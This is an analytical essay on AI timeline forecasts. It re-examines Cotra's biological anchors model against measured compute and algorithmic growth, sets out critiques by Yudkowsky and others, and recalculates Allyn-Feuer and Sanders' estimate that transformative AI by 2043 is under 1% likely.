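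Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to fall about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, which is a halving every 2.4 years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it equaled 1% of the output of the largest national economy. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy.

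Karnofsky summarised the resulting distribution as more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The curve never reaches 100%, partly because some of the probability is on requirements that no project could afford to meet this century.

### Which inputs proved wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in this kind of model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025, and in 2026 Astral Codex Ten drew on his work to review Cotra's forecast. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation. She hadn't accounted for developers lengthening their training runs, but her largest error was in how fast methods improve.

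Growth in effective computation is the growth in computation multiplied by the growth in efficiency. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured figure was 10.7-fold. Her central estimate of the requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, and we can estimate how much each error mattered by assuming constant growth.

| Assumption | Effective growth per year | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
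|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Measured growth in computation, Cotra's rate for methods | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's growth in computation, measured rate for methods | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Measured rates for both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the rate for methods alone removes nine of the ten years. (Cotra's own median was later than the first row implies because her growth rates slow down over time.)

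She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at an image-recognition benchmark but not at a system nobody had built, and because such a system might need progress on several separate problems. Both reasons are sensible, but adjusting for them moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Even the unadjusted rate would have given about 18 years.

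The threefold rate that replaced Cotra's is also uncertain, and its 95% interval changes the 12 years to anywhere from 9 to 15. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the original model for using single values for such inputs. If Cotra had used ranges, her forecast would have given more probability to early dates. Her actual forecast gave less than 10% probability to dates up to the one that Astral Codex Ten treats as today's typical median.

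Errors in the anchors matter less. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about three years, and at 3.6-fold by a little over five. Astral Codex Ten notes that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out. This stability doesn't support the medium-horizon anchor, because if the highest and lowest estimates are meaningless, they cancel out only by luck.

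Astral Codex Ten also argues that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, but its evidence doesn't show this. It cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 the best could do some that take many hours, yet they were not transformative. These measurements cover the tasks a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns the tasks it learns from. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, and they can still do work that takes hours. If anything, this suggests that training on short tasks achieves more than Cotra expected. Nobody has tested the short-horizon anchor itself either. Even if methods have improved threefold every year, the training of Claude Opus 4 amounts to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations by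 the standards of 2020, thousands of times less than 10³².

The curve's starting point is another problem. Cotra estimated how far the methods of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing human inventions with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet by Cotra's own rate of 30% a year, methods in 2000 were about 190 times less efficient than in 2020. The comparisons are a poor way to set the starting point if they give nearly the same answer despite a difference that large.

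The forecasts have moved as follows:

| Forecast | Median year |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | early 2050s |
| Cotra, revised in 2022 | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023, adding the effect of AI on AI research | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, recalculated by Crox in 2025 | 2030 |

Cotra said that her revision came mostly from further thought and conversation rather than from events. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure influenced the original date, and that if one input had come out differently, other inputs would have been adjusted to keep the date respectable. The blog's author replied that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the rate at which methods improve, because she had used the only suitable study then available. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision changed about five other things, so the model had plenty of room for adjustment. Readers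 can check the forecast's growth rates against later data even though they can't determine the forecaster's motives.

Recalculating with better growth rates gives a date of 2030, in line with current opinion. That agreement is limited evidence for the model, because current opinion may be wrong and no event has yet tested whether 10³⁵ operations is close to the true requirement.

### Do brain figures constrain engineers?

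Yudkowsky argued against the whole method in a 2021 dialogue. He said engineers will not build AI the way evolution built brains, so we cannot infer how much computation they will need from how much brains or evolution used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI's arrival from the year when computers first used 20 watts. Moravec had already made a forecast from brain comparisons, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the new one to do better.

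He also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median. Either existing methods would work faster than she expected, or they would take until the 2050s and researchers would probably find better ones in the three decades before then.

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the forecast. It assumes developers will use brute-force trial and error on enormous computers, and Karnofsky agreed that they almost certainly won't do exactly that. On his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote that a breakthrough, perhaps one inspired by neuroscience, could make the trial and error unnecessary and bring AI much sooner. The forecast is useful because it estimates when even a wasteful method would be affordable. If something other than computation were the obstacle, people would have strong incentives and several decades to remove it.

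This is the right way to use an upper bound on the hardware requirement. But Karnofsky's probability of about 50% by 2060 also depends on his claim about incentives, which none of the anchors supports. Yudkowsky's comparison of computation with watts is too strong. Computation is closer to what a thinking system needs than electric power is, and using more of it has reliably produced better language models, whereas drawing more power does nothing by itself.

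Yudkowsky's date looks better than Cotra's so far, though neither forecast has resolved. The shift to a new approach that he expected has less support, since progress since 2020 has come mainly from larger training runs and steadily better methods, much as Cotra assumed. The main candidate for such a shift is letting models reason at length before they answer, which has been important since 2024. This improves results by spending more computation on running a model, which Cotra's forecast didn't measure. According to Astral Codex Ten, the change is too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind, though it may have brought some abilities forward by a year or two.

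An older criticism applies to both Cotra and Moravec. In a 2014 study of well-known AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to arguments that go straight from Moore's law to AI. Even if computing power keeps growing on schedule, a forecaster still has to explain why that should produce the missing software. This objection was very strong in 2014, but researchers have since found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training computation grows, which supplies part of the explanation. No measured curve covers the remaining step from predicting text well to doing all the work that people do, so Cotra used anchors for that step.

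Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, give forecasts of this type a mixed assessment. They think trends in computation are informative because they follow from hardware economics and from investments by people who stand to lose money. Their main criticism is that nobody independent has tested the influential models, and that too few forecasts have resolved to show how reliable the forecasters are. They recommend deliberately challenging the core assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses, and comparing predictions with outcomes as they arrive. Crox's comparison is a small example of the last recommendation, and it exposed the faulty input within five years.

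Forecasts also depend heavily on how AI is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to deploy the machines, was 2116. If hardware doubles every 30 months, the 69 years between these dates allow about 28 doublings, an increase by a factor of more than 100 million. The choice of definition therefore probably matters at least as much as any error in the hardware requirement.

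Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and computation-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent, but people who answer surveys and trade in markets read the published models, and everyone has seen the same new AI systems. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

### An especially likely time, or too expensive until after 2043?

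AI Impacts holds that human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive around the time when hardware matches the brain. In the example of the 50-year forecast, some probability therefore shifts to the time when the hardware arrives, because some of the software may already exist by then. If AI doesn't arrive around that time, the extra probability disappears, leaving the chance that AI needs something besides hardware.

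Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use the cost of hardware to argue for a very low probability. They ask whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and be deployed on a large scale. They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply:

| Condition | Probability |
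|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Somebody invents cheap, capable robots and builds them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
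| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is likely to give a low result, but they believe they have allowed for alternative routes and for the links between conditions.

The 16% for running costs is the lowest of the ten. It is based on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and on an 80% chance that AI will need a rate within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Hardware in 2023 was estimated to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and was expected to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

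Their estimate of the gap was reasonable if one accepts their figure for the brain. At $1.50 an hour for an H100, $25 rents about 17 chips, which together peak at 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. That is 6,000 to 60,000 times slower than their figure for the brain. If speed per dollar doubles every 30 months, $25 an hour will buy about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2043. Even if it grows at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, $25 will buy only 1.5 × 10¹⁹. At these rates, hardware will match their figure for the brain at the human cost of $25 an hour between the late 2040s and the mid-2060s.

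The figure for the brain is much harder to defend because it is 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second. If his figure is right, one rented H100 is enough, running costs fell below $25 an hour years ago, and the period AI Impacts called "especially likely" had begun by 2023.

The same choice determines whether the world has enough chips. If each human equivalent needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could run about 16 million human equivalents at peak speed. If each needs 10²⁰ to 10²¹, the same chips could run between 16 and 160.

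Existing systems also do a great deal with far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought would probably be needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 10¹¹ operations per token, so at ten tokens a second it needs about 10¹² operations a second. An H100 at 40% utilization could do the arithmetic for about 400 such streams at once, at less than half a cent an hour each. Memory and idle time raise the real cost, and an AI agent working on a long task reads and writes much more than ten tokens a second. Still, a future system could use several thousand times as much arithmetic and cost less than $25 an hour. DeepSeek's model falls short of doing nearly all valuable work, so the comparison doesn't prove that the condition will hold, but 16% now looks far too low.

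Correcting it still leaves the forecast low. If the cost condition were certain to hold, the product would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. The estimate for chips and power depends on the same figure for the brain, and treating that condition as certain too gives 5.4%. Also leaving out robots, to forecast intellectual work only, gives about 9%. The result is still low because there is only a 24% chance of solving both software problems and a 38% chance of avoiding regulation, war and the other disruptions. The judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for gave probabilities between about 10% and 45%, so once the hardware is cheap enough, most of the remaining disagreement is about software and politics.
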